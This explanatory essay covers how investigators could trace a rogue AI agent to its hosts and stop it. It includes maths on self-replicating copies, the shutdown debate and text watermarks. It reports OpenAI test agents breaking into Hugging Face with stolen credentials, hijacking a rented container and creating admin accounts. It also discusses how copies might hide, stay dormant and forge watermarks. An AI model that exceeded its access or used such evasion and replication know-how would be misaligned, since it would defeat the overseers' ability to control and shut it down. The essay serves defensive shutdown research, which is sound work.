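# Tracing a running AI system to its hardware in order to switch it off

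## What tracing an AI system to a machine involves

Every AI system runs on one or more physical machines, called its hosts. Its operator is the person or organisation that started it or is responsible for it. Anyone who wants to switch the system off against the operator's will, or after the operator has lost control of it, must find the hosts or a company that can cut them off. Tracing means finding either of these from the outside, starting from what the system writes or does.

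*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists tracing among the abilities governments would need to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency. It gives tracking by IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) as an example, and warns that the job could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". This judgement appears in a short appendix and isn't based on a trial. Nobody has publicly reported authorities hunting down an AI system that kept itself running on hidden machines, so the existing evidence covers only parts of the job.

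A full trace begins with a text or an action, such as a threatening email or a break-in at a web service. The investigator then tries to establish which model produced it, which account or operator was behind the model, which IP address the traffic came from, and which building and machine used that address. Stopping the machine also requires a means of doing so and the legal power to use it. Few investigations need every step. If a company can identify and close the account, nobody may have to find the building. If the IP address leads straight to a rented server, it may not matter which model was on it.

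### Who holds the evidence

Attribution means establishing which model, and which person or organisation, is behind an action. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because the evidence is divided. The harmed service can see the actions, the user accounts involved and the network traffic, but these do not identify the AI company whose model is being used. The AI company keeps logs that link every call to an account, but it cannot see what the agent does in the outside world, so it cannot quickly find the harmful session among all the others. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intruder that had carried out many thousands of actions, and said the model behind it was still unknown.

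Website operators often cannot tell that a visitor is an AI agent. Browsers send a line of text, the user-agent string, that gives their type and version. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), many browsing agents use a browser built on Chromium, the software underneath Google Chrome, so their strings are generic, and neither the string nor the IP address distinguishes them from human visitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Seven publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six use Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from. These figures cover only what companies declare about commercial products, and someone trying to hide an agent would not sign its requests.

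AI companies are better placed, because they can search their own logs without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its investigators identified them. That count leaves out any accounts they missed. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it passed intelligence from such cases to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate.

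Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker to link the victim's evidence to the AI company's. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for instance an unusual reference code in a support message. The agent program passes the string to the model. The authorised body then gives the AI company the string and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs for the account. If the operator rewrites incoming text to remove such strings, the marker has to be part of the content the agent needs for its task, such as a combination of topic and tone. In tests on working agents, Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with plain strings when the operator was not trying to evade them. The method works only if the company still has the logs and the investigator can put text in front of the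 agent. Once the account is identified, investigators still have to trace it to a machine.

Investigators who have identified an account may still not know who is using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, so the account names were those of bystanders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes addressing this problem with "identity binding", which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making that identity public. Without such a link, investigators rely on payment records, contact details and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in.

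Network providers and cloud companies hold the evidence beyond the account. A network provider may know which customer had an IP address at a given moment, and a cloud company may know which customer rented a server and where that server is. Police start with little of this information, but they can compel the companies to hand it over, and they can enter a building. Chocron and colleagues think these ordinary methods are sufficient for individual incidents, but they worry about volume, because each case needs its own chain of requests across several organisations while agents act at machine speed.

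### The model and the agent program can run on different hosts

An AI agent is usually two pieces of software. The model takes in and produces text. The agent program sends the model a task, reads the reply and carries out any action it contains, such as opening a web page or running a command. The two can run on the same computer or on computers on different continents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the machines where actions were carried out in OpenAI's own tests as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud".

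Investigators may therefore have to find two machines, one running the agent program and one running the model. The victim's records point only to the first, which may hold no part of the model, so if police seize it, the operator can install the agent program on another computer and carry on with the same model. The model's host may be in an AI company's datacentre and serve many unrelated customers, so switching it off to stop one of them would be disproportionate.

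The easier remedy is to revoke the key, a long password that the agent program sends with each call so that the AI company knows which account to charge. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* says that malicious software that calls a commercial model while it runs gets its power from a built-in key and becomes fragile once the company revokes that key. Investigators can also use such a key as a lead. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes a search for the patterns of AI companies' keys in a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious software. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, so a key found in malware could be stolen.

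An agent with its own copy of a model's weights needs no such key. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and a host must load them before the model can run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief could copy those of a closed one. No AI company sees the calls such an agent makes to its model. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. To stop the agent for good, investigators must find every host with a copy of the weights.

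In a middle case, a commercial service runs an open-weight model for its customers. The service has accounts and can have logs, so an investigator can treat it much like any other AI company. Most of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which suggests that revoking API keys would stop most commercial agents today. The index is much weaker evidence about agents that try to stay hidden or whose operators try to hide them.

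### How much memory the weights need

The size of the weights limits where a model can run, and the arithmetic is short. A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Each takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish a model's weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to fewer bits, often 4, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 14 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 7 billion bytes, or about 7 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a gaming graphics card with 12 or 16 GB of memory. At 16 bits, the same model would need 28 GB, more than most gaming cards can hold. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB at 4 bits, which requires a server with several specialised AI processors. Seven processors with 80 GB each would hold the weights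 with a little room to spare.

These figures are minimums. A running model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users. An operator who accepts much slower output can keep part of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory or spread them over several machines. The formula therefore gives the total memory the hosts must supply between them, but only loosely limits what kind of machines they are. It can also be used to estimate how long the weights take to copy. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, 7 GB takes a little over nine minutes and 500 GB about eleven hours.

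### Datacentres, consumer machines and botnets

Barnett and colleagues describe a hopeful scenario, in which a rogue AI system has spread only to a few datacentres that authorities can easily locate and shut off. In their gloomier scenario, many copies are running on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under common remote control. They give no probability for either scenario.

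Datacentres suit the largest models and leave the most records. Each has an owner, staff, a large electricity bill and, if it rents out machines, customer accounts. A cooperative cloud company can match an IP address to a particular server without a physical search. Tracing is hard when the datacentre's owner refuses to help or the authorities do not know the datacentre exists.

Consumer machines are far more numerous, and no central company administers them. Most have only enough memory to run small models, though small models have been getting more capable. A computer running a 14-billion-parameter model draws about as much power as one running a demanding game, so a home's electricity use doesn't reveal it. But police can visit the owner, who may be willing to help.

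The owners of machines in a botnet do not know that someone else's software is running on them, and one botnet can span dozens of countries. But its size can be a poor guide to whether it can run an AI model. Many botnets consist of home routers and cameras with perhaps half a gigabyte of memory, which at 4 bits per parameter would be filled by the weights of a one-billion-parameter model. Such devices could relay traffic or host simple agent programs for a model that runs elsewhere, while hijacked servers and gaming computers could hold the model itself. Dismantling a botnet may therefore remove a rogue agent's connections to the outside world without affecting its model.

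### IP addresses, proxies and onion routing

Public registers show which organisation holds each block of IP addresses, so an investigator can usually tell within minutes whether an address belongs to a cloud company, a university or a home broadband provider. The investigator then needs that organisation's own records, which link the address to a customer and a machine for a rented server, or to a subscriber and a street address for home broadband. Because providers reassign addresses, a request for these records has to include the time of the connection as well as the IP address.

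Several machines can share one address. A home router uses a single address for every device in the house, so the trace leads only to the house, and somebody has to examine the devices there. Mobile networks and some broadband companies put many customers behind one address. To identify the right customer, the provider needs the exact time of the connection and its port number, which distinguishes simultaneous connections. If the website did not record the port, or the provider has already deleted its logs, the trace may end with a list of hundreds of households.

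A proxy is a machine that relays traffic, so the recipient sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's. Businesses and individuals routinely use proxies for ordinary reasons. Each proxy adds another organisation for an investigator to ask, which may be in another country or keep no logs. A proxy can also run on a stranger's machine. In the July 2026 intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents took over a container (an isolated software environment) that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to relay outgoing requests. Tracing those requests would have led an investigator first to a customer who had no part in the intrusion.

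Onion routing passes traffic through several proxies, called relays, so that no single one can link the sender to the destination. The sender's software encrypts the message in layers, one for each relay. Each relay removes its layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. Tor, the best-known network of this kind, normally uses three relays. The first relay's operator can see the sender's address, but only the last relay's operator can see the destination. To link the two, investigators need records from more than one relay, a way to match the timing of traffic at both ends, or a mistake by the sender. If this fails, a trace can still succeed through an account, a payment or a key, because none of these depends on the network path.

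### Ways of stopping a system

Once investigators have an account or a machine, they can stop the system in several ways, which differ most in what they leave behind.

| Measure | What it ends | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential, such as a key | Calls that use that credential | The account and its other keys, the agent program, the model |
| Suspending an account | All use of the service through that account | Other accounts, the agent program on the operator's own host, any data already copied elsewhere |
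| Ending a process | One running copy of a program | The stored weights and files, and any software set to restart the program |
| Disconnecting the network | Actions outside the machine, new instructions, further copying | The program itself, which can go on computing, and everything in storage |
| Cutting the power | Everything running on that machine | Weights and files on disk, backups, copies on other machines |

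Microsoft (2025) gives an example of the first two measures. Its investigators found a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer, that received its instructions through an OpenAI service. OpenAI identified and disabled the key and the account. That closed the channel, but somebody still had to remove the backdoor from each infected computer.

Cutting the power is the most thorough way to stop a single machine, but the weights survive on the disk, and the model can run again once someone restarts the machine and reloads them. Cutting the power also wipes the machine's working memory, where investigators might have found keys, the addresses of other hosts or signs of what the agent was doing, so responders often isolate a machine before they switch it off. When OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline in early July 2026, it preserved the storage.

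Operators have, or should have, their own stop controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of 30 products. Four products run autonomously but have no documented stop option, and some business platforms only allow operators to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The Index did not test whether the controls work.

OpenAI's response to the July intrusion used most of the measures in the table at once. On 20 July its responders shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the models, and at first blocked all outgoing network access from the research containers. These steps did not affect the model's weights, so OpenAI also moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. By 23 July it had reports that everything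 running on that family of models was shut down. Even though it was searching its own infrastructure, OpenAI had missed one version that was still in service with little traffic, which it shut down on 29 July after its staff found it.

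## Theoretical limits on finding every copy

OpenAI missed a running model while searching its own infrastructure, and investigators searching other people's machines would start with far less information. There is no public case of such a search to learn from, so any estimate of their chances has to rest on assumptions. The mathematics is simple, and most disagreement is about which assumptions hold.

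### Searching once for a fixed number of copies

Suppose a rogue agent has n copies, each on its own host, and makes no more during the search. Investigators find each copy with the same probability p, and finding or missing one copy doesn't change their chances with the others. The probabilities then multiply:

probability of finding every copy = p^n

If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 37% chance of finding all of 100 copies and about a 0.004% chance of finding all of 1,000. For an even chance of finding all 1,000, they would need about a 99.93% chance of finding each one, which means missing only about one copy in 1,440.

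The same search would find 990 of the 1,000 copies on average. This is a very good result if the aim is to reduce harm, but a poor one if the remaining ten can copy themselves.

If misses were random and independent, a second search of equal quality would leave each copy a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping both searches, and the chance of finding all 1,000 would rise to about 90%. But misses usually have causes that also affect the second search. If the ten copies missed the first time are on disconnected disks, or in a country whose authorities ignore requests, the second search will miss them too. The assumption that all copies are equally easy to find therefore matters more than the exact probability of finding each one. Investigators also don't know how many copies exist, so when a search finds nothing new, they can't tell whether they have finished.

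### What the copies have in common

The assumption of independence is too pessimistic when copies share something. If all the servers are rented through one payment account, its records may list them all. If all the copies take instructions from one command channel, investigators who gain control of it may see each copy connect. A flaw in software that every copy runs could let someone stop them all the same way.

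Let c be the probability that investigators find a link that exposes every copy, and suppose that otherwise they search copy by copy as before:

probability of finding every copy = c + (1 − c) × p^n

With c = 0.3, p = 0.99 and 1,000 copies, the chance of finding every copy is about 30%, compared with 0.004% without a shared link. Raising p to 0.995 without a shared link would increase the chance to only 0.7%. For a large population, almost all the chance of complete success therefore comes from finding something the copies share.

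The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* goes through the candidates for one kind of agent. These agents consist of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which an agent program uses while calling a model that runs elsewhere. Copying them takes about a second. The essay identifies four main ways to stop them:

- Hosting companies can shut down the servers, which works well for ordinary hosting and badly for decentralised systems that no single company runs.
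- Model providers can refuse the calls, but an agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.
- Payment companies can cut off the money, more easily with credit cards than with cryptocurrency.
- Someone can exploit a security flaw in the agent program, if its developers haven't already patched it.

The essay's overall estimate of the difficulty ranges from simple to very difficult. The hardest case is an agent that runs an open-weight model on decentralised hosting, so it doesn't depend on any company that could cut it off.

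Copies can also share habits. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models how agents turn rogue, warns that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster, and treats independence only as a baseline. Mistakes in hiding probably cluster too, so a habit that gives away one copy may give away the rest. Shared habits could also hinder investigators, since a way of hiding that works for one copy may work for all of them.

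### When the copies multiply

A search takes time, and the agent may be copying itself meanwhile. Let N be the number of copies, r the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and m the rate at which investigators remove them. Then

change in N per day = (r − m) × N

and the population shrinks only if m is greater than r. If the population would double every day without removals, r is about 0.69 per day (the natural logarithm of 2). The average copy must then disappear within 1 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.4 days, of starting up. That period has to cover noticing the copy, tracing it, obtaining any legal order and switching it off. If doubling takes a week, investigators have about ten days.

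This calculation is in one way more hopeful than p^n, because investigators never need to find all the copies at once. Suppose the copies would double daily if left alone, but investigators remove them twice as fast as new ones appear. The average copy then lasts 17 hours, the population halves every day, and after ten days only about one of 1,000 copies remains. The calculation's weak point is that it assumes m stays constant. Investigators will remove the easiest copies first, and if the last ten are on hosts that nobody can reach, m for those ten is close to zero.

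Surviving copies can still die out by chance. In the standard random version of this model, when the copying rate r is greater than the removal rate m, a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear with probability m ÷ r. If copying is twice as fast as removal, a single survivor and its descendants die out half the time. Ten survivors and all their descendants die out about once in a thousand times.

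Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, also consider cooperation between agents. In their model, agents try in each period to gain computing resources on which to start new agents. If agents work alone, a population of any size grows only when the chance that an attempt succeeds exceeds μ ÷ κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost per period and κ is the average number of new agents that each agent adds after a success. If agents pool their discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often, so the population grows above a threshold size and declines below it.

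In the paper's worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to break even. The success rate rises only slowly with group size, so a group needs about 463 agents to break even. Investigators facing 1,000 cooperating agents would therefore have to remove only somewhat more than half, and ordinary losses would eliminate the rest. They could also raise the break-even size by increasing the loss rate. On the same formula, a loss rate one quarter higher would raise it to about 2,900 agents.

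That sensitivity is also a reason not to trust any particular number. If the benefit from cooperation were twice as large, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 86. The inputs are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. They also assume that the fraction lost doesn't change with population size, although a larger population may be easier to detect. If a single agent working alone can replace itself faster than investigators remove it, there is no safe number of survivors.

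### A limited supply of hosts

Exponential growth cannot last, because each new copy needs a host with enough memory that it can rent, buy or break into. Let K be the number of such hosts. The usual way to include this limit is to slow the copying as the hosts fill up:

change in N per day = r × N × (1 − N ÷ K) − m × N

If r is greater than m, the population now levels off at K × (1 − m ÷ r). With 10,000 suitable hosts, daily doubling and an average life of three days per copy, it settles at about 5,200. Cutting the hosts to 1,000 lowers that to about 520. The population can fall to zero this way only if scarcity also slows copying, which it may well do if copies have to look for hosts by trial and error.

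K depends heavily on model size, because far more machines can hold a small model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports copying between machines in controlled tests and warns that containment becomes much harder once such copying works on cheap hardware.

K is larger still when the hosts already have everything required. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a malicious instruction might spread among 40,000 installations of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. Each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. With the most resistant model tested, 40% of attempts succeed, so each infected agent initially infects two more. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection levels off at around 95% of all installations. If they clean up half per cycle, the formula above still gives 75%. These projections assume that a cleaned installation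 is as vulnerable as before. Operators who also patched the weakness would reduce K and could end the outbreak.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes systems hard to switch off, reaches a similar view from examples such as wildfires and invasive species. People stop an expanding system by removing or protecting the resources it uses, or by otherwise slowing its growth. Often they can do neither and have to wait until it runs out of resources or learn to live with it.

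### Activity and concealment

The agent's behaviour affects p and m, which have been treated as fixed so far. An active copy is easier to find. Earning money creates payment records, and attacking a company creates logs and a victim with a reason to investigate. Messages between copies reveal addresses. Copying the weights means sending gigabytes over a network.

Multiplying probabilities, which works against investigators in p^n, helps them here. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the copy, it has a 37% chance of staying hidden after 1,000 actions and less than a 1% chance after 5,000. Real actions differ in how likely they are to expose it. An agent could almost indefinitely repeat a routine request that looks like ordinary traffic, while a single break-in might start an investigation.

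A dormant copy, at the other extreme, consists of weights and instructions stored on a disk but not running. It sends no traffic and draws no extra power, so investigators can find it only by examining that disk. But it also earns no money, does no harm and makes no new copies until a person, another copy or a scheduled program restarts it. If it is on a rented server, somebody has to keep paying the rent.

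"Every copy" is an awkward target because some copies may be dormant. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems, so their population could fall to zero while the weights remained on hundreds of disks. Deleting the weights of an open-weight model would achieve little, because anyone can download them again. Investigators would do better to look for what is specific to the rogue agent: its instructions, stored memory, credentials and money. If the weights were stolen from a closed model, though, every stored copy matters.

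According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an agent that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that calls a language model, so the first difficulty is noticing it. The essay recommends that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers and check them for signs of danger. Many legitimate businesses run such servers, so this pattern could only narrow the search.

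The trade-off limits how much a hidden population can do over a long period, but it gives less protection against a short burst of activity. An agent could stay quiet for months and then do serious damage in an hour, before anyone traced it.

### The debate over shutting down self-spreading AI

Writers on AI safety forums have argued for several years about autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing power and keeps copies of itself running without human help. Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one: that some copies would survive any realistic effort to eradicate them, and that the population would grow until it had a large share of the world's computing power. In the model with limited hosts, eradication depends on whether m can exceed r for the copies that are hardest to reach, while the size of the population depends mainly on K, so a population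 can be impossible to eradicate and still stay tiny.

Those who expect shutdown to be difficult mostly defend the first claim, with roughly human-level systems and a world like today's in mind. Large numbers of suitable processors are in private hands, and no authority tracks them. Some companies rent out powerful servers while asking customers little about themselves. One participant in the debate had just rented three, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, without any identity check. A rogue system could also pay people to act for it. If it operated as dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different accounts and methods, finding one group would not expose the others, and c in the earlier formula would be close to zero. Insurgencies and criminal hacking networks have survived determined efforts to destroy them, and some botnets have regrown after police dismantled them. None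 of this requires superhuman ability. The participant who made this case in the most detail said explicitly that they were not claiming rogue systems would obtain even 5% of the world's processors.

Sceptics reply that such systems would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding detection, while AI companies improved their own models with vastly more computing power. The rogue systems could catch up only by growing in number, which would make them more conspicuous. Sceptics concede that online crime is hard to stop, but think it is much easier to stop criminals from spending the proceeds on large amounts of computing. The biggest models are also hard to host. A model with ten trillion parameters needs 5,000 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which would fill about eight of those eight-processor servers.

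Competition from businesses that run AI agents openly is a further obstacle for rogue agents. These businesses will sell the same services and push prices down towards the cost of the computing. A rogue agent also has to pay to stay hidden, so honest work would leave it with little or nothing to spend on new copies. This argument is weaker for agents that steal money or hijack machines, because they don't need to sell anything at the market price.

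The best answer to the sceptics is that a small population of rogue systems might matter later. If governments agreed to slow AI development because it had become dangerous, rogue systems would not be bound by the agreement, and they have no employees for inspectors to question. One participant guessed that powerful rogue systems would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Sceptics respond that governments capable of enforcing a slowdown could also restrict rogue systems' access to processors. That seems likely to limit the number of copies, but governments might still be unable to remove the last ones. The other side thinks this might be considerably harder than the slowdown itself.

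Keeping a population small could also backfire. If the copies vary and pass on their differences, incomplete removal spares those best at hiding, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can spare resistant bacteria. One commenter concluded that authorities should not use a measure against such agents unless they are reasonably sure it will remove all of them. That goes too far as a general rule, since it would leave harmful agents running until such a method exists. The danger arises only if copies change often enough for selection to work on them, so removing some of a handful of identical copies still helps.

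The little evidence available favours the sceptics for now. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a pilot assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that agents as of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company running them, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Newer agents are more capable, and METR said the risk could increase rapidly. The finding also concerns companies searching for their own agents, with access that outside investigators would lack.

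The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario with forecasts attached, describes rogue AI systems spreading from the middle of 2026 and reaching about 100,000 copies by November. In the story, governments cannot remove them all without closing most datacentres, so they target the most harmful first while the total keeps rising towards saturation. Nobody has publicly reported a population anywhere near that size. Most of the scenario's copies earn money, and a population that large would leave many traces, so it probably doesn't exist, though a few quiet copies would be much harder to rule out.

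## Watermarks in AI-written text

A rogue agent that sends emails or publishes posts leaves text behind, even if it hides its network address. A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to text as a model generates it, and that a detector can test for later. The pattern is only in the choice of words, so readers see nothing unusual. Investigators who find a watermark may learn which company's model wrote the text, and can then ask that company for its logs.

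### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing the scores just before the draw:

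1. The software uses a secret key and the preceding token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", for instance two equal halves.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.
4. For the next token, it makes a new split.

The bonus multiplies a green token's odds by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, it still writes that token 99.3% of the time. The watermark therefore builds up where several words are plausible, and hardly affects the rest of the text.

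The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green list's share of the vocabulary. Then

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

gives the distance between the count and the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. In 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green, chance would produce about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, z = 30 ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2. Text without a watermark would score that high about once in 100,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4 as an example, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

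The watermark is easier to detect in longer text. If 65% of tokens are green, as in this example, z equals 0.3 × √T. At 50 tokens, z is only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would also reach. It passes 4 at about 178 tokens. If the software banned red tokens altogether, z would reach 4 after only 16 tokens, but the ban would sometimes prevent the model from writing the only correct word.

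These probabilities assume that each token in an unmarked text is like a separate coin toss. Repeated phrases break this assumption, because a combination of tokens that matches the watermark by chance is counted each time it appears. A detector can avoid this problem by counting each combination only once.

### Google's SynthID-Text

A fixed bonus slightly distorts the model's probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which can avoid this distortion by running a tournament between possible next tokens. For each round, a secret key and the last few tokens determine whether a candidate token has the value 0 or 1.

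With three rounds, the software draws 2³ = 8 candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. It pairs them up for the first round, where a candidate with the value 1 beats a candidate with the value 0, and a random draw settles ties. The four winners compete on their second-round values, and the last two on their third-round values. The software writes the overall winner as the next token.

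Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and there is only one round. If the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0, "big" wins three times out of four, because "large" wins only when both candidates are "large". When the preceding words are different, the key is just as likely to give "large" the 1 and "big" the 0. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can see that the choices follow it. The detector averages the values across a text, and the average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

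Google tested the system on live users by watermarking some of its Gemini models' responses and comparing how often people gave watermarked and unwatermarked responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran this test itself and published only overall results. The test also used the setting that preserves the model's probabilities by design. The result is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but the test didn't measure whether the watermark survives editing.

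### EU rules and the companies that mark text

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). Watermarking is one accepted way to comply under a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations have signed, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

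*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports the view of Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, that marking harms quality only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than many threatening emails.

Three large companies have described their text watermarks:

- Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024.
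- Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that it applies the watermark worldwide, and that older models will follow those launched since 2 August.
- OpenAI announced a system called textGrain in October 2026. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, it covers eligible users of those two products in the EU, while customers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can opt in anywhere.

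OpenAI's opt-in watermarking leaves a serious gap for tracing. Agent programs usually call a model through an API, and an operator who wanted to hide an agent would not opt in.

Investigators also need access to a detector. Each company has its own key and there is no shared service, so anyone with a suspicious text has to ask the companies one by one. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule*, that the public still had no effective tools for checking text. The police can still go to the companies directly.

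Outsiders without the key can hardly confirm that a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) sent thousands of prompts to Claude models and looked for word choices that shifted with the preceding text, as they would under a watermark. A published test found no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model has one. In a redesigned test, models had to write a long number and then choose a fruit. How often Fable chose one particular fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the number's last digit. For Claude Sonnet 5, the variation was 12 points in September and 47 in November, after Anthropic had added it to the list of watermarked models. Anthropic also added Claude Haiku 4.5, but it showed no comparable change. The results suggest that most of the models tested have a watermark, but the method needs thousands of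 responses to chosen prompts, so it does not work on a single email.

Even with the key, a positive result from Anthropic's detector shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, according to the company. Claude may have written the text, heavily edited a person's draft or translated it. If a rogue agent uses another company's model to write a message and Claude to translate it, investigators who follow the result will go to Anthropic, whose logs would contain only the translation.

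Someone could also forge a watermark. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev learned enough about green-list watermarks from a model's responses to imitate them. They spent less than $50, and their forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time. Investigators should therefore treat a detected watermark as a lead and check it against the company's logs.

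### Watermarks that carry a customer number

The published green-list and SynthID-Text schemes are "zero-bit", meaning that the detector measures only how strongly a text matches the key. A match can point to a company but not to one of its customers. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as an account or deployment number, so only this kind could lead from the text alone towards an account.

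One way to build a watermark that carries a customer number is to assign each token to one binary digit of the number. The software favours green tokens where the digit is 1 and red tokens where it is 0, and the detector takes a majority vote for each digit. Twenty digits are enough for about a million customers, but 200 tokens provide only ten votes per digit. If each vote is right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time for a given digit, but only about 2% of the time for all twenty. With 2,000 tokens, the detector would read the whole number correctly about 98% of the time. Error-correcting codes can improve on this, but reading a customer number will always take more text than detecting whether a watermark is present.

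A company could instead give every customer a different key and have the detector try them all, but this also makes errors more likely. With a million customers, at least 130 of the 200 tokens in the earlier example would count as green by chance under about eleven wrong keys. To keep the risk of any false match to 1%, the company would have to raise the threshold from 4 to about 5.6. Reaching that threshold takes about 350 tokens instead of 178.

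Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can verify this, because separate keys for each customer would leave no visible difference in the text. An audit of the company's key management could confirm or refute the claim. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) develops schemes for tracing text to individual users, so the obstacle to such tracing is more a decision about privacy than a technical limit.

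A customer number can lead investigators to a machine only if someone has kept records linking the number to an account and the account to the machine. If a company licenses its model to run on customers' own servers, it could give each deployment a number and record the address. But if a thief then copied the weights and the watermarking software, every copy would keep producing the original deployment's number. Investigators could tell that texts from many hosts had a common origin, and perhaps where the theft took place, but not where the copies were running.

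Chocron and colleagues propose planting strings that the agent has to read. A multi-bit watermark doesn't require this, so it would work on a message from an agent that had since stopped communicating, provided the company still had its customer records.

### Short texts, editing and translation

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark and set the detector to flag 1% of the unwatermarked answers. It detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. They used a simple detector that averages the values, and a trained one might do better.

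The detector did little better than chance on computer code, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The watermarked and unmarked versions were identical in at least a quarter of the code samples, and most of the samples were short. This seriously limits the use of watermarks for tracing agents, because an agent that breaks into a computer mostly writes code and commands.

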